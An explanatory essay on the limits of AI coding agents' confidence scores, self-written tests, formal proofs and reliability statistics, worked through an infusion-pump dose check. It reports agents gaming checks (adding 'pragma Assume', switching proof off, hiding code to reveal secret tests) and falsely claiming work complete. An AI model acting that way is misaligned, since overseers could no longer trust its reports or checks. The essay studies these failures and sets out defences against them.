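With the engineers' figure of 34.1%, Claude's gap in the middle column would disappear. But that column is an extreme bound, because it requires agents that solve at most half of the sound tasks to write a correct patch for every broken one. Some of the faults also inflate measured success. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the problem the engineers chose most often was tests that check too little, which let incomplete patches pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. An independent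 audit of the whole benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, puts the share of unsolvable tasks lower, at 15 to 24%.

Broken tests can also make a score look worse at ranking patches, because the "failed" group then contains correct patches with high scores. In the extreme case, GPT's 65 failures would be 30 correct patches and 35 wrong ones. If the 30 had scores like those of the accepted patches, the reported AUROC of 0.58 would be a mixture:

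0.58 = (30/65) × 0.5 + (35/65) × A,

where A is the AUROC for separating patches that are really correct from those that are really wrong. This gives A ≈ 0.65 for GPT, and the same calculation gives 0.58 for Claude and 0.52 for Gemini. Broken tasks could therefore explain much of the overconfidence, but they don't seem to be hiding a good score.

The older SWE-bench Verified has similar flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a February audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI chose them because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs, so they are not a typical sample. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the full benchmark. In one, the tests require a function called get_annotation, but that name isn't in the problem description, so a working solution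 that uses another name fails.

OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions, presumably from training. This could distort studies of confidence, since a model might recognize a patch as correct only because it remembers it. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then withdrew that recommendation in July.

### Reviewing a patch in the conversation that produced it

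The reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment started without the conversation in which the agent wrote the patch. Asking the agent to check its work in the same conversation is simpler but appears to make the check worse. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They compared a model's rating of a patch that the user supplied in a new conversation with its rating of the same patch when it appeared as the model's own earlier output. They also had models write and rate a patch in a single response.

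When models rated their own patches to SWE-bench problems, the AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in the turn after they wrote the patch, and 0.89 in the same response. Ratings given in the original conversation were higher mostly for incorrect patches. In another experiment, Khullar and colleagues planted comments in the code that encouraged unsafe practices, and kept only patches in which the model had followed the comments. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve these patches when the patches were presented as the models' own work.

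The bias depended on whether the patch appeared in the model's own part of the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had actually written the patch. Telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference, and allowing more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. A team that tests its AI reviewer on a fixed set of other people's patches could therefore miss the bias entirely.

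The 0.99 is hard to reconcile with the values near 0.6 on SWE-bench Pro. The models received the relevant files and wrote each patch in a single step, and they may have remembered some of the solutions. The drop from 0.99 to about 0.9 is more informative than the 0.99 itself. For the pump, starting a new conversation for each review is an easy precaution, but it won't be enough, because Kaddour and colleagues did this and still found large gaps.

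### Confidence that code is secure

Agents may also fail to notice when working code is open to attack. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, from June 2026, used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next to write 36,000 programs for 100 short Python tasks, each chosen to invite a particular weakness. Only 5 to 17% of the programs counted as secure, meaning that they passed their functional tests and resisted the benchmark's attacks. After writing each program, the model estimated the probability that it was secure.

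The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.25 for Gemini and 0.41 for Qwen. "False trust", the share of all programs that scored 0.8 or higher but weren't secure, was 34%, 18% and 38% respectively. Some of this overconfidence probably arose because the study asked the models to assume that each program passed its functional tests, but counted every program that failed them as insecure.

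The mismatch can't explain all the overconfidence, because the models' confidence was even less well calibrated on whether their programs worked than on whether they were secure. GPT-4o-mini's expected calibration error was about 0.57 for function and 0.41 for security, and Qwen's was about 0.77 and 0.24.

The results were much worse on 125 tasks from real projects, in which the model had to repair a known vulnerability in a large body of existing code. False trust rose to between 70% and 83%, and the ECE rose to about 0.7 for all three models. Both the size of the code and the kind of task changed, so we can't tell from the study which mattered more. The models were also small or old by late 2026. But a change to the pump is also a repair to existing software, so the figures from real projects are more relevant. Good scores on short exercises would be weak evidence that an agent can judge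 such a change.

### Finding an error is not the same as fixing it

A team might not need people to read every low-scoring output if the agent could simply try again. That requires more than a good score. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, separates how well a score detects errors from how much it helps to correct them. If a low score triggers a retry, then

change in correct outputs = wrong outputs repaired − correct outputs broken.

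The gate described earlier sent 379 outputs to reviewers, 159 of them wrong and 220 correct. Suppose the manufacturer returned them to the agent instead, and the agent repaired 30% of the wrong ones and broke 20% of the correct ones. It would repair about 48 and break 44, for a net gain of about 4 correct outputs. Even with a score that perfectly separated wrong outputs from correct ones, retrying would produce no gain if the agent replaced each wrong answer with another wrong answer.

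Sethi tested a small model in a text game about moving objects around a house and found that a score could identify failures without helping the agent avoid them. The software repeated each request in different words and scored how well the answers agreed. Across 30 tasks, the score separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.99. But in three rounds of those tasks, the agent succeeded in the same 33 of 90 attempts with or without the checks and retries. The checks used 4.32 times as many model calls.

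A larger follow-up with a better model was a weaker test than it appeared. On 60 arithmetic problems, the checks never triggered a replacement. In a related test, the model got only four of the 60 wrong. A statistically significant improvement required at least six changed outcomes, so even correcting all four errors would not have been enough. Sethi recommends counting the initial errors before running such an experiment and reporting how often the gate acts.

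The game and the arithmetic don't involve programming, but the security study found a similar problem in code. It recalibrated the confidence scores, then returned low-scoring programs to the model for up to three repairs. The repairs removed few vulnerabilities and frequently broke working programs. At the pump company, engineers can make the corrections instead, so a confidence score would still be useful if it only detected errors.

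### What a high score from a newer model is worth

Newer models may judge themselves better. There is less evidence about them, and much of it comes from work other than programming.

*Blind Spots* (2026) found that every model it tested overestimated its success before starting command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 overestimated by 13 to 15 points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41 points.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents that look up information and answer questions. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find, and mildly overconfident when other material buried it. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time.

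The results for GPT-5.6 Sol are detailed enough to estimate a likelihood ratio. With buried evidence, it gave a confidence of 60 or more to 123 answers, of which 97 were right and 26 wrong. It gave 90 or more to 96 of the right answers and 22 of the wrong ones, so the ratio for a score of at least 90 is

(96/97) / (22/26) ≈ 1.2.

An answer with a higher score has an 81% probability of being right, compared with 79% for answers overall. Lower scores were more informative, since four of the five answers that received them were wrong, but those four were only a small share of the 26 mistakes.

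High scores on code may be little stronger as evidence. The earlier estimate of the ratio for GPT-5.2-Codex was about 1.3. For ordinary reviews of finished patches, the ratio can't exceed 1 / 0.72 ≈ 1.4, even if every working patch scored 0.7 or higher. This limit rises to about 1.9 if we allow for 30 broken tasks per model in the way most favourable to the scores. The pump manufacturer could reasonably use low scores to choose changes for closer review, but it shouldn't reduce its review of a change because the score is high.

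Agents seem to judge their work more accurately when asked about smaller parts of it. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, tested Gemini models up to the recent 4.0 Argon. In a test with four of the earlier models, confidence was much more accurate for a single requirement than for a whole patch, which fails if it misses one case. An agent asked about the pump's alarm change should therefore rate its confidence in each requirement separately.

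Bui, who works at Google, found the confidence scores most reliable when they reflected a concrete check such as a passing test. People who trust only independent checks would reply that the team can look at the test result. Questioning the agent afterwards doesn't help either, because when a simulated user complained without naming a fault, the models' confidence fell about as much on correct work as on incorrect work. The models reversed their judgment on 12.2% of the requirements that the code met. These reversals almost never happened when the agent had recorded its claims and confidence before the complaint and had a rule for using that record.

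Newer agents also misstate results when nobody asks for a number. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69% of the false claims it examined overstated what the agent had achieved. One agent reported "All tasks complete" after two tests passed, although its code skipped some of the database tables it was supposed to repair. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the misaligned behaviour that other researchers found in 20,574 coding sessions. Both figures are shares of known problems, so they don't show how often an agent's report is false.

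Training might improve the scores. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) has an agent estimate at each step whether the whole job will succeed, while *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) trains a probe on the agent's hidden states for coding tasks. A manufacturer would still have to test either kind of score on its own work, because *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found no measure of uncertainty that was reliable across all the software tasks and models it examined.

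### Scores from outside the agent

A team can also ask a different model to judge the work. The surrogate described earlier did much better than the agent's stated confidence on difficult programming problems, but a different judge isn't always better. In a small test by Kaddour and colleagues with 25 tasks, GPT's average confidence was 74% in its own patches and 51% in Gemini's, and its ranking of Gemini's patches was worse than chance (AUROC 0.39). Gemini was more confident in GPT's patches (91%) than in its own (72%).

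An outside score can also be used to choose between several patches. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash chose between patches from three other models for each problem in SWE-bench Verified. The chosen patches passed 78.2% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the best single model. A perfect chooser would have reached 84.4%, so Gemini achieved less than a fifth of the possible improvement over the best model. The gain was about seven problems out of 500, and at least 82 of the benchmark's problems are faulty.

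An outside judge can also become less reliable as the agent improves. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested three judge models on patches from 35 versions of a coding agent, using 250 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The judges were more likely to accept failing patches from more capable versions, even on the same problems. The pattern also appeared in eight versions of a different agent. Better agents may make more plausible mistakes, or some of the "failing" patches may have been correct and the tests too strict, in which case the judges were right to accept them. Li had not yet had people review the patches independently, so both explanations remain possible.

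If the mistakes are real, correcting for the judge's past error rates can make matters worse. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of the old agent's correct patches and 20% of its wrong ones. A new agent is no better, with half its patches correct, but the judge accepts 30% of its wrong ones. The judge therefore accepts 55% of the new agent's patches, compared with 50% of the old agent's. To correct for the judge's errors, the team subtracts the old 20% and divides by the difference between the two old rates:

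(0.55 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) ≈ 0.58.

The correction increases the apparent improvement from 5 points to 8, when there was no improvement. In Li's data, using error rates from the old version raised the average error in such comparisons from 3.8 points to 19.5.

Li's remedy is to test a sample of current outputs from both versions and use the judge only to supplement the results. With 80 tested tasks, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the uncertainty about the difference between versions by only 5%. The manufacturer could get about the same benefit by testing nine more tasks.

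## What checks miss, and how agents pass them without doing the work

Agents judge their own work badly, which is a reason to use independent checks, but those checks can also miss errors. GNATprove accepted every proof obligation in the security software that Philipp had agents write, yet some of that software was still wrong. An agent can also make a check pass without doing the work the check was meant to verify.

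### Faults in fully proved code

FrodoKEM, one of the post-quantum schemes, comes in several sizes. To encrypt a message, it packs a few of the message's bits into each number in a table, and how many depends on the size. The agent's encoder always packed two, which is correct only for the smallest size. GNATprove had proved only that the code has no run-time errors, and packing too few bits doesn't overflow a number or read outside an array. The code also passed the published tests for the smallest size, and only the tests for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

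The fault in the SSH software got past more checks. After two computers agree on a secret, SSH derives each encryption key by hashing four values in a fixed order: the secret K, a hash H of the opening exchange, a letter X that identifies the key, and a session identifier. The agent's code put X before H. GNATprove discharged every proof obligation because no contract specified the order. The opening exchange with OpenSSH also worked, because it depends only on H. The fault appeared when the first encrypted packet decrypted wrongly. If the agent had written both ends of the connection and tested them together, both would presumably have derived the same wrong keys and the test would have passed.

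Functional proofs don't rule out timing leaks, which can reveal a secret key, because they relate a program's outputs to its inputs and don't cover how long it takes to run. Philipp required the agent's code to pass two timing tools, TIMECOP and dudect. He gives no example of a leak that they caught, and they would miss any leak that their runs don't trigger. Timing matters for the pump too, because a dose check that always computes the right limit can still finish too late to stop the motor.

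The proofs also depend on parts of the system that they don't cover. They apply to the source code, but the device runs machine code from an unverified compiler. Some code, such as the code for network connections, can't be written in SPARK, and GNATprove assumes that this code meets its contract.

### When the specification is wrong or silent

A specification may be wrong, or it may omit the property that matters, and the prover's output looks the same either way. The FrodoKEM fault seems more like an omission, since the proof covered only run-time errors, although Philipp presents it as a correct proof of a wrong specification.

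Filling such a gap doesn't always help. Suppose Philipp had told the agent to write the order of the four SSH values into a contract. The agent had already misread the standard, so it might well have written the same wrong order into the contract, and GNATprove would have proved that the code followed it.

A proof can also cover less than its label suggests. *Pre-QED* (2026) warns that people may call a whole software library "verified" when the theorem covers only one sequence of calls. Suppose the pump's proof covers only a nurse who enters the patient's weight and then sets the rate. Another nurse, treating a child, sets the rate to 350 units per hour and then corrects the weight from 70 kg to 10 kg. The pump accepted the rate because it was within the limit for 70 kg. Unless a contract requires the pump to check the rate again after the weight changes, the child receives seven times the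 limit even though the proof is still valid.

*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) predicts that as agents get better at writing code and proofs, the main difficulty will be turning an informal intention into the right specification. It gives agents a tool that tries a draft specification on sample cases. A pump manufacturer could do something similar by having a clinician mark combinations of weight and rate as allowed or forbidden, then using a program to compare that list with the contract. Including a 2.5 kg baby in the list would have exposed the rounding problem before anyone wrote the code.

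### Weakening the check

In the faults so far, the agent's code was wrong and the checks were too narrow to show it. In specification gaming, the agent satisfies a check without achieving what the check was meant to establish. This is what Philipp's agent did when it suppressed obligations that it couldn't prove and reported success. The project was ML-KEM, another post-quantum scheme, and the agent used a SPARK command called `pragma Assume`, which makes the prover accept a statement as true. In the pump's dose check, the same trick would look like this:

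```
Rate := Requested;
pragma Assume (Rate <= 5 * Weight);
```

The postcondition now follows from the assumption, so GNATprove proves it for every weight and request. But the code no longer limits the infusion rate. If the manufacturer ships the pump with run-time checks switched off, a 10 kg child whose nurse requests 100 units per hour will receive 100.

A human reviewer caught the assumptions in ML-KEM, and Philipp then forbade them in the agent's instruction file. The agent began avoiding failed proofs another way, by marking many parts of the code `SPARK_Mode => Off`. This setting excludes code from proof, so that code produces no obligations that could fail. Philipp couldn't ban the setting outright because some code needs it. He still relies on the instruction file and human review to prevent both behaviours.

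Ordinary software could enforce a more flexible rule than a ban. In *TLA-Verus* (2026), agents write proofs for Verus, a verifier for Rust that has similar commands for declaring a fact without proving it. A program compares the agent's submission with the original task and rejects any such command the agent added. Commands already in the task can stay. The program also finds new ones hidden inside macros, which are shorthand for other code. At the pump company, the harness could stop whenever an edit adds an assumption or excludes code from proof, and continue only if a named engineer approves.

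*Vero* (2026) tests whether agents can build whole verified projects in Lean. Before grading a submission, it restores everything outside the places where the agent was allowed to write, so a weakened specification reverts to the original. It then accepts only proofs that rest on a fixed list of axioms, which are statements Lean accepts without proof. This second check rejected 368 results. Four projects with very large numbers of cases to prove accounted for 232 of them, which suggests that agents take shortcuts mostly where a legitimate proof is long.

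An agent can also undermine a specification without editing it. *Vero* describes how a declaration elsewhere in a project can replace Lean's normal ordering of decimal numbers, even in specifications the agent never touched. The pump's contract would still read "Rate <= 5 * Weight", but "<=" would mean something else, so a reviewer who read only the contract would find nothing wrong.

### What cheating does to a measurement

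Gaming makes it harder for a manufacturer choosing an agent to find out how capable it is. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the attempts in which it caught the model cheating.

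| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure |

METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task rules out. In one task, one model that METR tested hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, the same model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness, though it thinks the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect the rate.

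METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative. Even the lowest figure depends on METR catching the cheating, since an undetected cheat counts as a success. A pump manufacturer should therefore ask any supplier who advertises a success rate how it looked for cheating and scored what it found.

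Anyone relying on an outside evaluation should also check who controlled the published result. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Claims that the work is finished

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared what coding agents said they had built with what they delivered. In each of 25 tasks, a coding agent had to create, extend or improve another agent, for jobs such as translating scientific papers or analysing a database. In most tasks, the coding agent could practise on two example cases, and the researchers then tested the finished product on six it hadn't seen.

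For tasks in which an agent created a new product or improved an existing one, they also checked the agent's final report against its own record of the work.

| | Creating | Improving |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that claimed completion | 23 | 17 |
| Of these, contradicted by the records | 6 | 3 |
| Reports that admitted partial completion or failure | 19 | 2 |
| Of these, contradicted by the records | 0 | 0 |

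Nine of the 40 claims of completion (22.5%) were therefore unsupported. This probably underestimates how often such claims are misleading, because Wang and colleagues counted a claim only when the agent's own records contradicted it, not when the product failed on the unseen cases. In four of the nine, the agent reported that code worked although it had never run the final version. Admissions of failure were more reliable, but there were only 21 of them, so the true rate of false ones could still be as high as about 13%.

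The products that agents delivered also gave false reports. When run, 13 of 33 extended products reported results that their own logs or files contradicted. One left four of its five required kinds of output empty in every unseen case but still reported that its run was complete.

Eleven of the products that agents created from scratch scored at least 90 out of 100 on the practice cases but averaged 9.9 on the unseen ones. For the database task, one agent wrote a 2,073-line program that recognised phrases from its two practice cases and ran queries written specially for those cases. It failed all six unseen cases, five of them within a hundredth of a second.

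An AI judge that scored the source code of every newly created product without running it didn't reveal the problem either. With the weakest agent excluded, products that scored zero on the unseen cases averaged 44.2 for their code, and the others averaged 45.8. Human reviewers might have done better, but the result supports keeping some tests where the agent can't see them. Telling an agent to write and run more of its own tests was a poor substitute. It raised the average score from 39.2 to 48.9 on one task and from 29.6 to 31.2 on another, but scores varied by more than those gains between runs with the same instructions.

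These tasks were very hard, and some of the agents used small models. A dose check is a much smaller job, so false claims about it may be rarer. The pump manufacturer still has no good reason to replace the test log with an agent's statement that it ran the tests.

### A healthcare platform that nobody read line by line

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a person who relied almost entirely on such checks. She had no formal training in software engineering and used coding agents to build a platform that a healthcare practice uses for notes, scheduling and payroll. She couldn't have written it alone or realistically read all its code. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and studied six months of project records.

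She kept control of a few important decisions. She approved each plan before an agent carried it out, tried the result on a private copy of the system, and decided whether it went live. She also chose which lessons from past work went into the rulebook that agents load each session. The system's design and file permissions prevented the agents from accessing the practice's real data. Within those limits, one agent wrote the code and another reviewed it in a new conversation. For difficult decisions, she asked models from several companies for separate recommendations.

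When she confirmed a fault, an agent fixed it, searched for similar ones and, where appropriate, added a test. She recreated the fault each test was meant to detect, to check that the test could fail. Ferris and Bonilla later compared the project's checks with four outside lists of security concerns that nobody had consulted when creating the checks. The checks covered 69 of the 84 items, or 82%. That is a good result for someone without training, but the lists are public and the models had probably seen them. Covering an item doesn't show that the platform is secure. Ferris and Bonilla don't report how many faults each reviewer or test found, so we can't tell from the study which reviewers and tests were worth having.

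The checks themselves failed in several ways:

- Some backup monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that anyone could restore the data.
- An audit stopped running, and nothing reported a failure.
- A report calculated its pass rate from only the checks that had returned a result. Suppose 20 of 200 checks don't run, 178 pass and 2 fail. The report would give a pass rate of 178 / 180, or 99%, when only 89% of the checks had passed.
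- A monitor mistook legitimate long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

The clearest failures involved things the operator couldn't see. She could try a scheduling page herself, but she needed software to check whether a backup was usable. For the pump, the equivalent might be a fault log that has to survive a power cut. A test that only confirms that the software called the "save" function would have the same flaw as the backup monitors, so a better test would cut the power and then read the log.

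The study covers one person and one platform, and the operator helped create the process she was describing, so it can't show that the process reduced the number of faults. The reviewing agents also used the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have had the same blind spots, and starting a new conversation wouldn't remove those.

### When the code and the tests share a mistake

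Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes to the pump and misreads the requirement in 50 of them. A separate tester who works from the requirement makes the same misreading in 10% of those cases, so 5 wrong changes pass. If the agent writes the tests after the code, it might repeat its own misreading 80% of the time, and 40 wrong changes pass. Assume that every correct change passes as well. The share of wrong changes among those that pass is then

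5 / 955 ≈ 0.5% with the separate tester, and 40 / 990 ≈ 4% with the agent's own tests.

Before any testing it was 5%, so the agent's tests have achieved very little. A hundred more wouldn't help if they all contained the same misreading.

The 80% figure is invented, but Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured the effect in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They collected faulty solutions to short Python tasks from five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They then had the same models write tests, either in the conversation that already contained the faulty code or in a new one that contained only the task description. The tests written after the code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for those written from the description alone.

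The usual signs of a good test suite didn't reveal the difference. Both kinds of tests ran at least 95% of the lines of code on average. Asking the model to reason step by step, or to question and correct its own tests, didn't eliminate the difference. When the prompt included the code, adding the task description had no statistically significant effect, so the models seem to have based their tests mainly on the code.

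The likelihood ratio used earlier for confidence scores also applies to tests. If correct code always passes and faulty code fails only when the tests detect the fault, a pass has a ratio of 1 / 0.86 ≈ 1.2 for tests written after the code and 1 / 0.75 ≈ 1.3 for the others. The estimate for GPT-5.2-Codex's high confidence scores was also about 1.3, so for these faults, a pass from the agent's own tests was about as weak as evidence as a high confidence score. But Konstantinou and colleagues chose faults that were hard to detect, and either kind of test would catch more ordinary faults. Their tasks were also much smaller than most industrial software.

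A proof can have the same weakness when one model writes the specification and another writes the code. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) tested this on the rules for who may join a clinical trial, such as limits on age or blood values. One model turned the rules into a formal condition, another wrote a program to apply them, and Dafny checked whether the two agreed. When both models received the same list of facts that a program had extracted from the text, Dafny accepted 50 of 52 programs at the first attempt. This is not strong evidence that the programs applied the rules correctly, because the shared list left the models hardly any opportunity to disagree.

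Maji then had each model read the original text for itself. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, agreement fell to 59.3% of 91 documents. In another 26.4%, the two readings set incompatible limits for the same thing. A newer pair of models agreed on only 34.4%. Some of this disagreement arose because Maji told one model to keep to the wording and the other to infer implied limits. In one case, the program called the formal condition it was supposed to match, and Dafny accepted it.

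### Separate versions, outside answers and human readers

One remedy is N-version programming, in which several agents write the same program and the system decides the output by vote. It works best if the versions fail independently. In an experiment that Knight and Leveson published in 1986, 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program, and their versions failed together far more often than expected by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed an initial screen of 200 tests.

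At least two programs failed on the same input for 429 of a million test inputs. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened for about 115. Many of the shared failures came from especially difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, and changing the model or the programming language didn't remove these failures.

Voting still helped. A single program failed on an average of 387 inputs, while a group of three that decided by majority failed on an average of 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 (68%) had no failures at all. But independent failures would have made voting far better. A single program's failure rate was about 0.000387, and a majority can be wrong only if at least two of the three programs fail. With independent failures, the average group would therefore fail at most

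3 × 0.000387² × 1,000,000 ≈ 0.45

times in a million inputs. The actual figure was nearly 300 times as high. A manufacturer that calculated its pump's safety by assuming independence would be wrong by about that factor.

Running three versions of the dose software in every pump may also cost too much. The manufacturer could get some of the benefit during development by having several agents each write the dose check, running every version on the same inputs, and giving people the cases where the results differ. These differences often point to an ambiguous requirement. But if the requirement doesn't say whether the limit applies per hour or per day, and every agent assumes per hour, the comparison won't reveal the gap.

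Checking against answers from outside the project can catch a mistake that every version shares. Philipp found the FrodoKEM and SSH faults this way, using the published FrodoKEM tests and OpenSSH, which both came from people who had never seen the agents' work. He didn't separately audit the tests that the agents wrote, and he acknowledges that an agent could build the same wrong assumption into its code and its tests. The pump's dose rule has no published answers, so clinicians would have to work out the correct limits for a range of patients, including the smallest babies, and keep those limits from the agent until it had finished.

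Some faults will probably be found only by a person who compares the specification with its source. Philipp considers this comparison the main duty left to people, since the machine already checks the proof. But it isn't easy, and Kaufman's programmers accepted about half of the incorrect assertions they were shown. The pump's dose rule fits in one line, so two clinicians and an engineer can argue about every word. A full specification of SSH or of the pump's alarm system could run to many pages, and a reviewer with a long queue may read it no more carefully than they would the code.

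## How much evidence is enough: failure rates and certification rules

Every check lets some errors through, so safety engineers ask how often the finished product may fail and what evidence could show that it stays within that limit. Suppose every change that the pump manufacturer's confidence gate accepted proved correct, and the pump has never failed a test. How much this record proves depends mainly on how many cases it contains.

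### What a clean record proves

Suppose each case fails with probability p, and the cases are independent. The chance of seeing n cases without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

This chance drops to 5% when np = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. If p were higher than 3/n, a record with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that p is at most 3/n, which they call the rule of three.

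*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to tests that try to make AI models produce harmful text. A model that gives no harmful output on 520 prompts could still give one about once in every 174 prompts. A model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a 73% chance of giving no harmful output on a well-known set of 313 prompts.

Suppose the pump manufacturer wants to claim that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the changes its gate accepts are wrong. It needs about 30,000 accepted changes that people have checked and found correct. If the gate accepts 500 changes a year, collecting them would take 60 years. At 45 minutes per check, reviewers would spend 22,500 hours, or about 12 years of one person's full-time work, on changes the gate was supposed to save them from reviewing. Conformal methods have the same problem, since even the simplest guarantee at that level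 needs 9,999 error-free cases.

A single error sharply increases the amount of testing needed. In an example from *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests learned control systems, 45 runs without a failure are enough to claim a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. If one run fails, the same claim requires 77 runs in total. For the pump's gate, one wrong change would raise the requirement from 30,000 to about 47,000.

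The cases also have to be independent. If the 30,000 changes came in groups of ten near-copies, they might count as only 3,000 separate cases, which would support a claim of 1 in 1,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds situations in which failure-free tests add no confidence, because the assessor can't rule out that the tests passed for some reason other than reliable software. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) analyses a situation in which doubts about independence hardly change the answer. An assessor would want to know which situation the manufacturer's tests resemble.

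### A billion hours

The share of changes that are wrong isn't enough to work out how often the pump fails, because a wrong change might cause a failure every hour or almost never. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

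The best-known target for failure rates comes from aviation. A catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the working life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes, which gives a target of roughly one failure in a billion hours. Even a system that just met this target would, according to Littlewood and Strigini, have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

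By the rule of three, testing alone would need about three billion failure-free hours to support that claim. The table gives the time for several targets, assuming the pumps run day and night.

| Target: at most one failure in | Failure-free hours needed | One pump | 10,000 pumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 18 minutes |
| 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 30 hours |
| 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 4 months |
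| 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 34 years |

The last column is optimistic for the easier targets, because ten thousand pumps that each run for 18 minutes won't reveal a counter that overflows after a day.

Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also considered whether a team could save time by fixing bugs as they appeared and projecting the improvement forward. From a trend fitted to one program's first six bugs, they projected that the team would have to remove 23 bugs to reach aviation's level, and that finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini also found diminishing returns in data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the testing had taken 22 times as long as the expected time to the next failure,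 and after 130, it had taken 70 times as long. The faults that fail most often tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the software less.

Butler and Finelli did find an exception for software that runs rarely but is quick to test. The pump's dose check may qualify. Suppose nurses set the rate ten times a day. One failure in a billion hours is then one failure in about 420 million settings, and the rule of three requires 1.25 billion test runs. At a thousandth of a second each, a computer could finish them in about two weeks. The software that drives the motor runs continuously, so the exception doesn't cover it.

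Cheaper computing has made such simulations more practical since 1993. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept this but point out that other doubts then matter more. A program has to check the 1.25 billion answers, because nobody could do it by hand. If the manufacturer's checking program also rounds weights to whole kilograms, every run for a 2.5 kg baby will pass despite the error. The test inputs must also match real use. A team that draws its weights from adult wards won't test any babies, however many runs it does.

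### Starting with some confidence

These calculations treat the software as a black box, but an assessor usually knows more about it, for example that the team proved part of the code correct or has built similar pumps before. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the assessor believes about the failure rate before seeing the test results.

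Littlewood and Strigini first considered an assessor who knows nothing. After n hours without a failure, this assessor's probability of no failure in the next t hours is

n / (n + t).

There is therefore an even chance of running another n hours without failure, and only a 1 in 11 chance of running another 10n. The paper concludes that anyone who wants assurance of very high reliability from a feasible amount of testing must start with strong beliefs that have a scientific basis.

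Few people can honestly state a complete prior. They may only be able to state a partial belief, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000". Conservative Bayesian inference works with such beliefs. It searches all the priors that fit the stated belief and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies this method to self-driving cars.

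Bloomfield and Rushby use this method for a team that is 95% confident that its software has no faults. If the software then runs for n hours without failing, they say, the team can expect it to run for another 10n. To see where that comes from, let c be the team's initial confidence and x the chance that faulty software would have survived the test. The chance of no failure in the next 10n hours is

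(c + (1 − c)x¹¹) / (c + (1 − c)x).

Fault-free software always survives, so c appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Faulty software has to survive all 11 periods of n hours in the numerator, but only the first in the denominator. With c = 0.95, the result is lowest when x is about 0.78, where it is 96.4%.

| Confidence before testing that the software has no faults | No failure in another n hours | No failure in another 10n hours |
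|---|---|---|
| No information | 50% | 9% |
| 41% | At least 78% | At least 51% |
| 95% | At least 98.7% | At least 96.4% |

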